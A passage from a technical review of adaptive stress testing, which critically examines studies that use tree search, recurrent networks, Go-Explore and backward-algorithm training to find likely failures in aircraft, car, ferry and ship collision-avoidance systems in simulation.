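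Only the reward is new. With the superscripts 1 for the system under test and 2 for the baseline, a complete run scores

$$G = R_E\big(e^{(1)} - e^{(2)}\big) - d^{(1)}\big(1 - e^{(1)}\big) + d^{(2)}\big(1 - e^{(2)}\big) + \sum_t \big(\log \rho^{(1)}_t + \log \rho^{(2)}_t\big),$$

where $e$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $R_E$ is the failure bonus. Leaving the likelihood terms aside, the four possible outcomes score as follows.

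| System under test | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Stays safe | $R_E + d^{(2)}$ |
| Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Stays safe | Stays safe | $d^{(2)} - d^{(1)}$ |
| Stays safe | Fails | $-R_E - d^{(1)}$ |

The top row is the outcome the tester wants, but its score still includes the baseline's miss distance, so two such failures aren't ranked by likelihood alone. The distance appears to be in feet, because the average scores in the timing experiment are between about −2,200 and −1,400, while the near collisions that Lee and colleagues describe have log-densities between about −43 and −8. If so, an extra 100 feet of separation in the baseline run outweighs any realistic difference in likelihood. The search finds encounters in which the two systems perform clearly differently, but there is less reason to think these are the most likely ones. Capping $d^{(2)}$ once the aircraft in the baseline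 run are safely apart would fix this.

As long as both systems behave alike, the two simulators are in the same state and a shared seed produces the same pilot commands in each. Once one system issues an advisory and the other doesn't, the states differ, and the same seed may produce different commands. Lee and colleagues present this as an advantage, since each simulator keeps drawing disturbances that suit its own situation. But when ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't, the reason may partly be that the pilots happened to turn differently. To separate this effect from the difference between the systems, an engineer could record the commands from the failing run and replay them in the other simulator wherever they still make sense.

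In the experiments, Lee and colleagues also penalized runs in which a pilot accelerates hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about those cases and wanted to see others. This penalty requires the simulator to report something about commands and advisories, so the search received slightly more information than the three standard values.

### ACAS X against TCAS

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with 3,000 iterations each and kept the ten best paths from each search. Each encounter took three hours on a single processor, so the full set took about 8,100 processor-hours. They then swapped the two systems and searched another 2,700 encounters.

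| System under test | Baseline | Paths returned | Paths with a near collision | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues are reassured that the search found 39% more near collisions for TCAS, since random simulation had also shown ACAS X to be safer. But the path counts are weak evidence that it is. Ten paths from one search tend to be variations on the same event, and even if all 67 were independent, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 39 would arise by chance about one time in five. The number of encounters is a better measure. If the systems were equally easy to break, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would arise about one time in twenty. The main evidence that ACAS X is safer comes from the random simulations, where it cut the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% across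 three sets of encounters, one of them with 75 million.

The individual encounters are more informative than the counts because they show each system's tradeoffs. In one, two aircraft approach each other with vertical speeds above 70 feet per second. TCAS issues no alert, and they cross safely. ACAS X advises both to level off, but they are moving too fast to do so before they cross in altitude. It then strengthens the advisory in the original direction, which now brings them back together. In another, one aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS resolves the conflict because it alerts earlier. ACAS X alerts late by design to spare pilots unnecessary warnings, and these encounters show the drawback of that choice. Lee and colleagues consider the flying in all of these encounters very rare in operation.

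In the TCAS failures, by contrast, two aircraft approach almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issues its advisories just as they cross. Following the advisories brings the aircraft closer, so TCAS reverses the advisories. Because the pilots respond to the reversal after a delay, the aircraft cross a second time and then a third, when they nearly collide. ACAS X issues its advisories slightly earlier in the same encounter and does not reverse them.

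Lee and colleagues suspect the tracking software. Neither TCAS nor ACAS X can measure the other aircraft's vertical speed. Both estimate it from altitudes reported in 25-foot steps, but ACAS X uses a more sophisticated filter. One aircraft changes its vertical speed just before the first advisories, when a slow filter would do the most harm. This explanation fits the evidence, but a search that uses only seeds and returned numbers can't confirm it. That would require examining the filter's estimates or running TCAS with ACAS X's filter.

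The results went to the ACAS X team during development and became part of the certification case. RTCA, the US body that sets standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

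## Learning a search policy from past disturbances instead of state

Seeds suit a tree search but not a neural network. Koren and Kochenderfer wanted to keep the 2018 neural solver without giving it the simulator's state. Their new solver sets the disturbances directly, and during a run it bases each one only on those it has already chosen.

### Why the history can stand in for the state

The argument needs two conditions. The solver must control everything random in the simulation, and the tested system must always respond to the same inputs in the same way. The next state then depends only on the current state and the disturbance:

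$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t).$$

Applying this rule repeatedly from the start of the run gives

$$s_t = F_t(s_0, x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Two runs with the same starting condition and the same disturbances are therefore in the same state at step $t$, including the tracking filter's estimate and any memory inside a compiled binary. Koren and colleagues had already noted in their 2018 crosswalk paper that this makes it possible to return to an earlier state by replay. Koren and Kochenderfer use it to choose the network's input.

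The history of past disturbances can hold more information than the four numbers per pedestrian that the 2018 network received, because the history also determines the filter's estimate.

But nobody gives the network the function $F_t$, so it has to learn whatever part of it matters. Suppose the simulator updates the pedestrian's speed and then the position, in steps of length $\Delta$. The position after $t$ steps is

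$$p_t = p_0 + v_0 t\Delta + \Delta^2 \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} (t-k)\, a_k,$$

where $p_0$ and $v_0$ are the starting position and speed and $a_k$ is the acceleration at step $k$. A network that reads the state gets $p_t$ for free. One that works from the history has to build up something like this sum, and the car's position is harder still, because it also depends on the filter and the driving rules.

### A run that could be planned in advance

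The simulator is deterministic, so from a fixed start the score of a run depends only on the list of disturbances. The best run is therefore one fixed list, which the solver could send without using the state or the history. Information about the state can still make that list easier to find, because what the solver learns in one situation applies to similar ones.

By default, AST Toolbox runs a simulation *open-loop*, which means that the solver generates all the disturbances before the run begins. Its *Tutorial* gives the example of simulators that read a scenario from a file and then run to the end. A policy that reads the state at each step can't work with such a simulator. The tutorial says that using the state when it is available "can be faster and more efficient", but it gives no measurements.

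In black-box mode, the simulator template in AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.simulators.ast_simulator* returns the same starting conditions after every step. The tutorial's example isn't fully black-box, though, because its reward function reads the true positions of the car and the pedestrians.

### The recurrent policy, step by step

A *recurrent* neural network carries a memory from one step to the next. This memory is usually called the network's hidden state, which is confusing here because it has nothing to do with the hidden state of the simulator. At the crosswalk, the policy works as follows:

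1. The network takes the previous disturbance $x_{t-1}$, which is six numbers for one pedestrian, and its own memory $h_{t-1}$.
2. It computes a new memory $h_t$.
3. From the memory it computes $\mu_t$, the mean of the next disturbance.
4. The solver draws $x_t$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and sends it to the simulator.
5. The simulator advances one step and reports whether there was a collision. The solver receives its reward, and $x_t$ becomes the next input.

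By the last step of a 50-step run the history has grown to 294 numbers, and the network has to compress what matters into a memory layer of 64 units. Koren and Kochenderfer used *long short-term memory*, a type of recurrent network with a separate store $c_t$ that it updates by addition:

$$c_t = \phi_t \odot c_{t-1} + \iota_t \odot \tilde{c}_t.$$

Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new information, and the gates $\phi_t$ and $\iota_t$ have entries between 0 and 1 that set how much of its memory the network keeps and how much new information it adds. When $\phi_t$ is close to 1, the memory keeps a running total, which is roughly what the network needs to turn accelerations into a speed. Simpler recurrent networks pass their whole memory through the same weights at every step, and over a long run the training signal tends to shrink to zero or grow very large.

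The Gaussian's variances are trained separately and don't depend on the history, as in the 2018 network. Training also uses the same algorithm, trust region policy optimisation. The history is useful even from a fixed start because the disturbances are drawn at random. If a draw makes the pedestrian move faster than the Gaussian's mean would, the network receives the actual values at the next step and can slow the pedestrian down again.

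The amount of simulation is uncertain because the paper gives the batch size both as 500,000 steps and as 1,000 runs of at most 50 steps, which would be at most 50,000 steps.

### Learning over a range of starting conditions

The network described so far has to be retrained for each starting condition, such as a car starting exactly 35 metres away. But Koren (2021) writes in *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* that designers are often interested in a whole space of similar scenarios with slightly different starts.

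Koren and Kochenderfer's second network takes the starting condition $s_0$ as an input at every step, together with the previous disturbance. It needs $s_0$ because each training run begins from a new random start, and the same disturbances from two different starts lead to two different states. The car's distance and speed vary, as do the pedestrian's position and speed. The pedestrian starts 2 to 6 metres back and up to a metre to either side of the crossing's centre line, and walks at 0 to 2 m/s.

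They expected this to work because slightly different starting states should require similar disturbances. The method needs the simulator's `Initialize` call to accept a starting state, whereas the seed-based interface only reset to a single fixed one. Letting the tester set the starting state is usually much easier than exposing the state at every step, but it isn't possible with a program that always starts the same way.

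### What happened at the crosswalk

To compare the solvers, Koren and Kochenderfer divided the range of starting conditions into 32 bins by splitting each of the five variables in two. They ran the tree search, the state-reading network and the first recurrent network separately from the centre of each bin. They trained the generalising network once on the whole range, then tested it from the same 32 centres, and again by sampling starts from each bin and keeping the best result.

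| Solver | Information during a run | Bins with a collision | Average reward of the collisions | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | History | 21 | −192.92 | −145.80 |
| Feed-forward network | Simulator state | 29 | −229.80 | −139.38 |
| Recurrent network | History | 30 | −236.25 | −125.51 |
| Generalising network, bin centres | History and start | 25 | −148.48 | −98.85 |
| Generalising network, whole bins | History and start | 32 | −133.86 | −91.67 |

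Only the comparison between the feed-forward network and the first recurrent network directly tests the effect of access to state, and a difference of one start in 32 is far too small to be meaningful. It isn't surprising that the recurrent network worked without the state here, since the best run from a fixed start is a fixed list of disturbances and 50 steps is a short time to remember. The two networks also differ in architecture, so a cleaner test would compare the recurrent network with and without the state.

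At the bin centres, the generalising recurrent network had a much better average reward than the other recurrent network, −148 against −236. Its best reward was also much better, but it found collisions from five fewer starts. It had never trained on those centres specifically. Training on neighbouring starts probably helped it find likelier ways to cause a crash, which a network confined to one start missed.

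Koren and Kochenderfer conclude that the generalising network far outperforms the others. The evidence supports this for finding the likeliest failure anywhere in the range, but separate training did better at finding whether a particular start can end in a collision. The 32 out of 32 for whole bins also shouldn't be compared with the 30 for bin centres, because the generalising network's result for each bin could come from the easiest start it sampled, while the others had only one start per bin.

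The experiment didn't include a state-reading network trained on random starts, so it doesn't show whether access to state would help a solver that has to cover a whole range of them. That task is harder, and state might matter more there.

The average rewards must include only the starts from which a solver succeeded, since a single miss subtracts at least 100,000 points. The averages may therefore overstate the performance of both the generalising network, which had 25 successes, and the tree search.

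The scores also indicate how likely these failures were. Each step subtracts the disturbance's Mahalanobis distance from the score. That distance averages about 2.35 for a random draw from the disturbance model, so 50 steps of ordinary behaviour score about −118. The first recurrent network averaged −236, which is a distance of at least 4.7 per step, and only about one random draw in a thousand exceeds that. Most of the collisions it found were therefore very unlikely. The generalising network averaged about 3 per step if its runs lasted all 50 steps, and about one random draw in five exceeds that.

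By the same arithmetic, the tree search can't have drawn ordinary disturbances as the aircraft search did. Its best collision scored −146, and random draws over 50 steps almost never score that far from −118. It probably sampled from a wider distribution, which makes it a poor substitute for the seed-based method.

The single generalising network also needed much less computing. It levelled off after about 100 rounds of training, while the 32 separate networks were still improving after 500. Koren and Kochenderfer counted the separate networks' rounds both one after another and as a batch updated together, and the generalising network was ahead at every point under both counts.

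### A ferry tested with and without state

Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel (2024), in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, built two versions of AST for one ship simulator. They said they knew of no earlier experiment comparing black-box and grey-box simulation for AST. They tested an earlier version of the collision avoidance software for milliAmpere 2, a small electric passenger ferry that carried about 1,500 people across a canal in Trondheim during a three-week trial in 2022.

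The software keeps the ferry on a fixed path and avoids other vessels only by changing speed. Every second in the simulation, the solver sets the target speed and heading of one or two other vessels and adds noise to the ferry's estimate of their positions. The simulation counts a collision when the ferry enters a diamond-shaped region around another vessel.

Most of the collisions the search found were vessels ramming the ferry while it stood still, so Vatle and colleagues changed their definition of failure to count a collision only if the ferry was moving.

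In the grey-box version, the solver sets the disturbances itself and receives the position and heading of every vessel after each step. The black-box version uses seeds, as the ACAS X search did. Each version ran for 50,000 episodes with one fast vessel.

| Version | Solver controls | Solver receives | Episodes | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey box | Speed, heading and noise | Positions and headings, failure flag, miss distance | 50,000 | 4,493 | 9.0% |
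| Black box | Seed | Likelihood, failure flag, miss distance | 50,000 | 4,035 | 8.1% |

Vatle and colleagues conclude that the two versions are about equally good at finding failures, and recommend the black-box version to testers who don't know the simulator well. This advice seems reasonable for a similar simulator, since the loss was small, but the result is weak evidence about the effect of access to state.

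The two versions differ in two ways, because the grey-box solver both received the state and set the disturbances directly. The black-box solver used seeds, so the result doesn't test Koren and Kochenderfer's approach. A count of failures also doesn't measure their likelihood, which AST is supposed to optimise.

The biggest gap is that the comparison has no random baseline. A fast vessel that starts on a course near the ferry's path may hit it fairly often by chance. If random seeds produced a collision in 8% of episodes, the similar counts would only show that neither solver had learned anything. The difference of 458 failures would be far too large for chance if the episodes were independent, but episodes within one search are not independent, and each count comes from a single set-up.

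One of the collisions shows that the grey-box solver didn't have the full state either. The ferry's software updates its picture of other vessels every four seconds. In a run with two vessels, it updates at 52 seconds and plans to pass behind one of them. That vessel then turns quickly and collides with the ferry at 55.6 seconds, just before the next update. The time since the last update determines how long a turn goes unnoticed, but positions and headings don't include it. A recurrent network could learn to track this time, so here a history of disturbances may give the solver information that the exposed state leaves out.

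### Memory against no memory, with repeated training

In their ship study of November 2026, Sitorus and colleagues ran a different and more careful comparison. They gave all their solvers the same partial observations, so they could test whether memory helps when some of the state is missing. One solver was a recurrent network trained by *proximal policy optimisation*, a simpler relative of the trust region method. Another used the same algorithm with a feed-forward network, which has no memory, and a third used soft actor-critic, also without memory. They trained each solver from scratch five times, at an average of five to seven days per run, and counted how many of 100 traffic situations it caused a collision in.

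| Solver | Average share of situations with a collision | Range over five trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation with memory | 66.8% | 64–69% |
| Proximal policy optimisation without memory | 65.2% | 58–71% |
| Soft actor-critic without memory | 51.8% | 43–57% |

Memory made almost no difference to the average. The 1.6-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 2.4 points, and the network without memory did better in three of the five trials. Sitorus and colleagues think the recurrent structure helps with limited observations and point out that its results varied less. That may be right, but five runs are too few to establish a difference in spread.

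Memory was probably of little use in this set-up. The observations include the tested ship's position, heading, speed, throttle and rudder commands, and the other ships' relative positions and speeds. A run also has at most ten decisions, because each of two ships has at most five waypoints.

The repeated trials are the most useful part, because the first trial alone would have suggested that memory has a large benefit. In that trial, the solver with memory scored 68% and the one without scored 58%. Koren and Kochenderfer report no repeated trainings for their crosswalk networks, so there is the same reason to doubt the smaller differences they found.

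A policy can miss a collision that another solver would find, so its failure to cause one should not be treated as a sign of safety. In one case, the tested ship is much faster than the other two, and both versions of proximal policy optimisation steer too cautiously to reach it. Soft actor-critic, the weakest solver on average, finds a collision by taking a much wider interception angle. In other cases, the target ships are too slow or too far away for any solver to cause a collision. A policy trained over many starts is rewarded for its average performance, so an engineer who needs an answer about one start should also train on that start or try several solvers.

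### Where the history falls short

The equation $s_t = F_t(s_0, x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})$ fails if the simulation contains randomness that the solver doesn't control. Suppose that in a 50-step crosswalk run, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the simulator added a hidden random acceleration with a variance of 0.1 to the pedestrian at each step. By the formula for $p_t$, the solver's best estimate of the pedestrian's position would be off by about 0.66 metres by the end of the run, which can decide whether there is a collision. A solver that read the position would not have this error.

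A history then gives only a probability distribution over states, called a *belief state*:

$$b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid \text{history up to } t).$$

Adding observations to the history narrows this distribution. Sitorus and colleagues do that, and their recurrent network has to learn an approximation of $b_t$. Koren and Kochenderfer's network receives no observations during a run, so it cannot correct its estimate. The same problem arises if the tested system acts at random, as a neural controller does when it samples its actions.

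Long runs are difficult even if everything is deterministic, because the list of past disturbances grows with every step and the network has to learn what to keep. Long short-term memory makes this easier, but the published crosswalk runs last 50 steps. A one-hour flight simulated once per second has 3,600 steps, so a good result at the crosswalk doesn't show that the same network could handle a history that long.

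The solver needs the most precise picture of the scene where the tested system's behavior switches abruptly. The collision avoidance system in the ship study can respond to only one vessel at a time. At each assessment, it computes a risk score for every vessel it considers a threat and responds to the one with the highest score. When two scores are nearly equal, a small error in the solver's picture of the scene can make it mispredict the system's choice and everything that follows. In a deterministic simulator, the history of disturbances determines that choice, but the solver would need a very accurate memory to recover it. With access to the system's internal state, the solver would need to read only one variable to know the choice.

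A hidden variable is even harder to handle when its effect is delayed. If a disturbance early in the run starts a timer inside a controller, and the timer changes the controller's behaviour a minute later, a network without observations gets no sign of the timer until the reward arrives. It has to learn from rewards alone to retain information about the early disturbance.

Another drawback of history-based policies is that, after training, they can't react to the tested system, because their only input is their own past disturbances. If developers update the car's software and the car now brakes earlier, the policy network still computes the same means from the same history, using weights it learned from the old version.

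Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach, using adversaries that read the state and respond to what the tested car does. They want tests that stay useful after small software changes, because a full search before each merge would take too long and recorded failures may no longer occur when replayed. They set out conditions under which a policy that causes a violation will also cause one from nearby starts and against a car with somewhat different dynamics. They try the method on cruise control, lane merging and yellow lights in a driving simulator. Their search follows written rules about how other road users may behave and doesn't look for the most likely failure, so it doesn't compete directly with AST.

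Even a policy that observes the tested system may not transfer to a changed version of it. Sitorus and colleagues changed their collision avoidance system to turn left instead of right and reused the trained recurrent policy, which does receive the ship's position and rudder commands. The policy's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. After another 10 million training steps, with the left-turning or right-turning system chosen at random for each run, it reached 55%. All these rates come from the same 100 traffic situations used in training, so they don't show how well the policy would do in new ones.

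## Finding failures with sparse feedback or an expensive simulator

Most of the searches described so far used a miss distance as guidance and a simulator fast enough for many thousands of runs. A project may have neither. Most remedies restart the search from the middle of an earlier run, so they work best when the simulator can save and restore its state.

### When the reward leads away from failure

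Suppose the crosswalk reward subtracts 100,000 points for any run without a crash, however close the car came, and one point per standard deviation for unusual disturbances. At one step, the solver gives the pedestrian a three-standard-deviation acceleration toward the road, and the car still passes safely. That run scores −100,003, while a run in which nothing unusual happens scores −100,000. The acceleration might have led to a crash if the right disturbances had followed, but it only lowers the score by three points.

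Until the search finds its first crash, training therefore moves the policy toward average disturbances, which makes a crash harder to find with each round. Koren and Kochenderfer point out that this problem is worst for mature systems, which fail only after a series of unlikely disturbances.

Without a miss distance, the reward in AST is both *sparse* and *deceptive*. Reinforcement learning researchers call a reward sparse if it seldom arrives and deceptive if it leads the agent away from the goal. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that searches for disaster survivors and loses points for damage to itself. The robot gets damaged long before it finds a survivor, so it may learn not to explore.

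Removing the likelihood term until the first failure would end the deception, but all safe runs would then score the same. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes this problem in the pole-balancing exercise, where every successful test returns the same reward. Its proposed method ignores the reward. The tester specifies the value of each input that should be hardest for the agent, and the method prioritizes the region around those values while spreading its tests evenly. The tester must therefore already know which input values are hard.

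### Go-Explore with and without the simulator's state

Ecoffet and colleagues developed Go-Explore for video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. The algorithm keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, which it calls *cells*, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
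2. Return to it without trying anything new on the way.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace an old entry if the new route to it scores better or is shorter.

The second step is the main difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds random variation throughout a run, so it seldom returns to a distant situation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the algorithm scored over 43,000 points without any knowledge of the game, almost four times the previous best.

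A cell has to group similar states and keep meaningfully different ones apart. For the games, Ecoffet and colleagues shrank each screen image to 11 by 8 grey pixels and treated identical shrunken images as one cell. They returned to a cell by resetting the simulator to a saved state. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the algorithm, adds the option of training a policy to return to a cell. It also states that any simulator's inner state can be saved and restored, which is true in principle but often not in practice, as the coupled ship simulations show.

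Koren and Kochenderfer wanted a version for black-box simulators, which return neither a picture nor a state. They index each cell by the time step and the latest disturbance, rounded to a grid:

$$\text{index} = \text{hash}\big([t, \tilde{x}_t]\big).$$

The solver returns to a cell by replaying the disturbances that led there. This roughly doubles the number of simulated steps if the chosen cells are spread evenly along a run.

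This index can group very different situations together. Suppose two runs both have a disturbance close to zero at step 30, but the pedestrian has already hurried into the car's path in one and is still on the pavement in the other. Both runs belong to the same cell, so the archive keeps only the one with the better score. Without a miss distance, the score up to that point measures only likelihood, so the archive will probably keep the harmless run. The index also separates nearly identical situations, such as the same scene with different latest sensor errors.

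How often this happens depends on the grid. With five divisions for each of the six disturbances, there are 15,625 possible cells per time step, so two runs would seldom share a cell and the archive would store almost every run separately. A coarser grid would merge more runs that have nothing in common. A better index might use the pedestrian's position, which the solver could compute from the starting conditions and the accelerations it has already applied. The simulator could remain a black box, but the tester would need to know how it moves pedestrians.

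The solver chooses cells at random, with probabilities proportional to

$$v_c\left(1 + \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{n_{\text{chosen}} + 0.001}} + \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{n_{\text{seen}} + 0.001}}\right),$$

leaving out some negligible constants. Here $v_c$ estimates the best score obtainable from the cell, $n_{\text{chosen}}$ counts the runs that started from it, and $n_{\text{seen}}$ counts the visits to it. A cell seen once and never chosen has about three times the weight it will have after its first use. The original algorithm favoured cells at higher game levels, and Koren and Kochenderfer put $v_c$ in place of the level. However, every reward in their problem is zero or negative, so $v_c$ is too. The formula as printed would then favour the worst cells, unless the code shifts the values first.

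### Training backward from a known failure

Go-Explore finds a failure but does little to make it more likely. For that, Koren and Kochenderfer use the *backward algorithm*, which trains a neural network on one example of success, called a demonstration. It comes from Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. In their version, it works as follows:

1. Start the agent near the end of the demonstration, where only a few more actions are needed.
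2. Train it from there by ordinary reinforcement learning until enough of its runs score at least as well as the rest of the demonstration. Salimans and Chen required 20%.
3. Move the starting point a little earlier and train again.
4. Stop when the agent succeeds from the very beginning.

They explain the benefit with a toy problem. An agent walks along a cliff with $N$ positions and gets a reward only at the far end. At each position it chooses between two actions, one of which makes it fall. An agent that starts from the beginning and acts at random needs about $2^N$ attempts to reach the reward, or about a billion for $N = 30$. With a demonstration, it has to learn only one new action at a time, and the total effort grows as $N^2$, which is 900 for $N = 30$.

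In Montezuma's Revenge, the trained agent scored 74,500, more than the human demonstration's 71,500. It could do better because it samples its actions and keeps any that improve the score. Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs, so Salimans and Chen couldn't repeat it to see how consistent the result was. The method worked much less well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. *FlashRFCL* (2026) still uses the idea, training agents with a reverse curriculum from demonstrations on tasks where the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

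In AST the demonstration is a failing path from another solver. If the path ends in a collision at step 50, training might start at step 45, with the pedestrian already in front of the car. Many disturbances lead to a crash from there, so the solver can learn which of them are likely. When training moves back to step 40, the solver has to learn only five more steps.

Koren and Kochenderfer changed one rule to limit the computation. They train the solver for a small, fixed number of rounds from each starting point, then move the starting point back whether or not the solver has matched the original path. This makes the algorithm a local search around a known failure. It can replace an unlikely lunge with a gentler movement that has the same result, but it is less likely to find a completely different kind of crash.

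### Three solvers on the crosswalk

Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with a tree search and a recurrent network on the three difficulty levels described earlier. Only the easy level included the distance between car and pedestrian in its reward. Each solver ran for 100 rounds with a batch size of 500.

| Level | Distance in the reward | Steps | Tree search | Recurrent network | Go-Explore |
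|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | Found a failure | Found a failure | Found a failure |
| Medium | No | 50 | Found a failure | None | Found a failure |
| Hard | No | 100 | None | None | Found a failure |

On the easy level, the network found the most likely failure and Go-Explore found the least likely. On the medium level, the tree search found a more likely failure than Go-Explore did. Go-Explore's advantage is therefore that it finds any failure at all when a run is long and the reward gives no guidance.

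The backward algorithm improved every failure it started from. On the easy level, it brought the failures from the tree search and the network very close to the best possible score, which is zero. Go-Explore's failure improved a lot too, but was still less likely than the one the network had found without help. These gains come partly from extra computing, because the backward algorithm ran for another 100 rounds with a batch size of 5,000, ten times as large. Koren and Kochenderfer didn't give the original solvers the same extra budget, and on the easy level the network was still improving when it stopped.

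The network may have found nothing on the medium level because the reward did not include the distance or because the pedestrian starts further back. A run with the new position and the old reward would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The shorter time steps of the hard level double the number of choices and also make random pushes less effective, because each push lasts half as long before the next one replaces it. As a result, a pedestrian with random accelerations strays about 30% less from the average path over five seconds. Go-Explore still found failures on the hard level, and its results were similar to those on the medium level after adjusting for the number of steps. This is probably because it can restart from any step of an earlier run, while a tree search optimises mostly the early steps.

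### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

A detailed driving simulator may compute camera images and tyre forces and run the car's complete software at every step, which makes thousands of training runs impractical. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) first finds a failure in a faster, less detailed simulator, then uses it as the demonstration for the backward algorithm in the detailed one. The original path doesn't have to produce a failure in the detailed simulator, as long as a similar path does.

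Their first four case studies use variants of the crosswalk simulation, with a different simplification in each:

- **Time steps.** The cheap simulator takes 10 steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. To convert a path, they repeat each disturbance five times.
- **Rounding.** The cheap simulator rounds every state variable to one decimal place.
- **Tracker.** The cheap version of the car has no tracking filter and reacts directly to noisy measurements.
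- **Perception.** The detailed car detects the pedestrian with 30 simulated laser beams and builds a map of occupied space. The two simulators have different kinds of sensor noise, so only the pedestrian's accelerations carry over.

The fifth uses Nvidia's commercial simulator DriveSim as the detailed simulator. The table gives the number of simulation steps before the first failure. The last column is for a solver that also starts with the network trained in the less detailed simulator.

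| Case | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Detailed steps, with the cheap network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Rounding | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| Tracker | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| Perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |
| DriveSim | 265,450 | Not tried | 4,060 | Not reported |

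The backward algorithm cut the number of detailed steps by 56% to 95%. Whether this saves time overall depends on how long a simple step takes compared with a detailed one. In the tracker case, a new network saved 26,200 detailed steps but needed 112,000 simple ones, so the method saves time only if a simple step takes less than about 23% as long as a detailed one. In the perception case, it would save time even if both took equally long.

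The method could save a lot of time on a simulator like DriveSim, where the 4,060 steps took ten hours, or about nine seconds each. At that speed, the roughly 45,000 steps that direct search needed in three of the other cases would take more than four days. But nobody ran a direct search in DriveSim for comparison. The car there also still used the simple driving rules from the crosswalk scenario, so the experiment shows that the method can run on an industrial simulator but doesn't yet show that it finds faults in industrial software.

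Koren and colleagues report that reusing the old network was faster whenever it worked, but in other trials it found no failure where a new network did. They suspect that the old network had settled on a narrow range of disturbances and no longer explored enough. They recommend trying the old network first and training a new one if it finds no failure.

Much of the backward algorithm's advantage in step count depends on access to the simulator's state. A training run that starts ten steps before the end of a 50-step path takes ten steps if the simulator can restore the starting point, but 50 if the solver has to replay the path. Koren and colleagues seem to have restored saved states, since they count the shorter runs as a saving and ran the disturbances found in the low-fidelity simulator in the detailed one to record the right state variables.

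The failures are probably far-fetched. In the first three cases, they scored between −730 and −820, while ordinary disturbances score about −118 under the reward and disturbance model of the earlier crosswalk studies. The backward algorithm's failures scored better than those from direct search in all four comparisons, but each search stopped at its first failure, and the paper gives only one result per method.

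### Failures that exist only in the cheap simulator

Some failures found in the simpler simulator do not occur in the detailed one. For example, a car without a tracking filter might brake late because of one bad measurement that the filter would have smoothed out. Koren and colleagues call such failures spurious and use a simple rule to reject them. Training starts ten steps before the end of the path, and the starting point moves back four steps whenever the algorithm finds a failure. If the algorithm finds none within a set number of rounds, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the algorithm rejects the path.

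Rejecting a spurious path should take little compute if the simulator can restore states, because the first training runs are short. However, all five case studies ended in a failure, so they don't show how often the rule rejects a spurious path or discards a real one. Missed failures are harder to detect than spurious ones. A fault in the laser perception software can't appear in a simulator without lasers, and a search that starts from low-fidelity failures may never come near it. Koren and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it acceptable for finding an instructive failure, but not for estimating a failure probability.

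Other methods switch between simulators during the search. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, let the algorithm choose the simulator for each test. A follow-up, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024), explains that a statistical model predicts how close each scenario comes to a failure in each simulator, and the algorithm weighs the expected information from a test against its computing time. Shahrooei and colleagues found failures about as well as with the detailed simulator alone, using much less computation. These methods search scenario parameters for the worst violation, not the most likely one.

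*Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) starts in the simulator that takes the least compute and switches between simulators depending on how well it has modeled the current part of the problem. Despite the title, it needs access to state, because it learns state transitions and translates states between simulators. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) uses a substitute for the tested agent rather than for the simulator. It trains a failure predictor on the substitute, then corrects the predictor with tests of the real agent.

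### Systems that give an answer only at the end

Moss and colleagues tested flight management software whose trajectory predictor takes a complete flight plan and returns a complete flight path, so it has no intermediate steps to reward. They could have called the predictor with partial plans, but each call took a lot of computation. Instead, they treated each waypoint as one step of the search and called the predictor only after the last one. With 12 waypoints and 5,000 runs, this means 5,000 calls instead of as many as 60,000.

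At each step, a seed determines the direction and distance to the next waypoint and the direction and speed of the wind there. The tree search receives no reward while it adds waypoints. It gets one score for the finished plan and passes that score back to every choice in the tree that led to that plan.

A failure is an inconsistency in the predicted path. Each turn is part of a circle, so its length should equal its angle times its radius. If the two differ by more than 10 feet, the run counts as a failure. With $\Delta$ as the largest difference in feet, the miss distance and the score are

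$$d = 100 \log\frac{10}{\Delta}, \qquad R = \begin{cases} 100\,(\log p - d) & \text{if the run fails} \\ \log p - d & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

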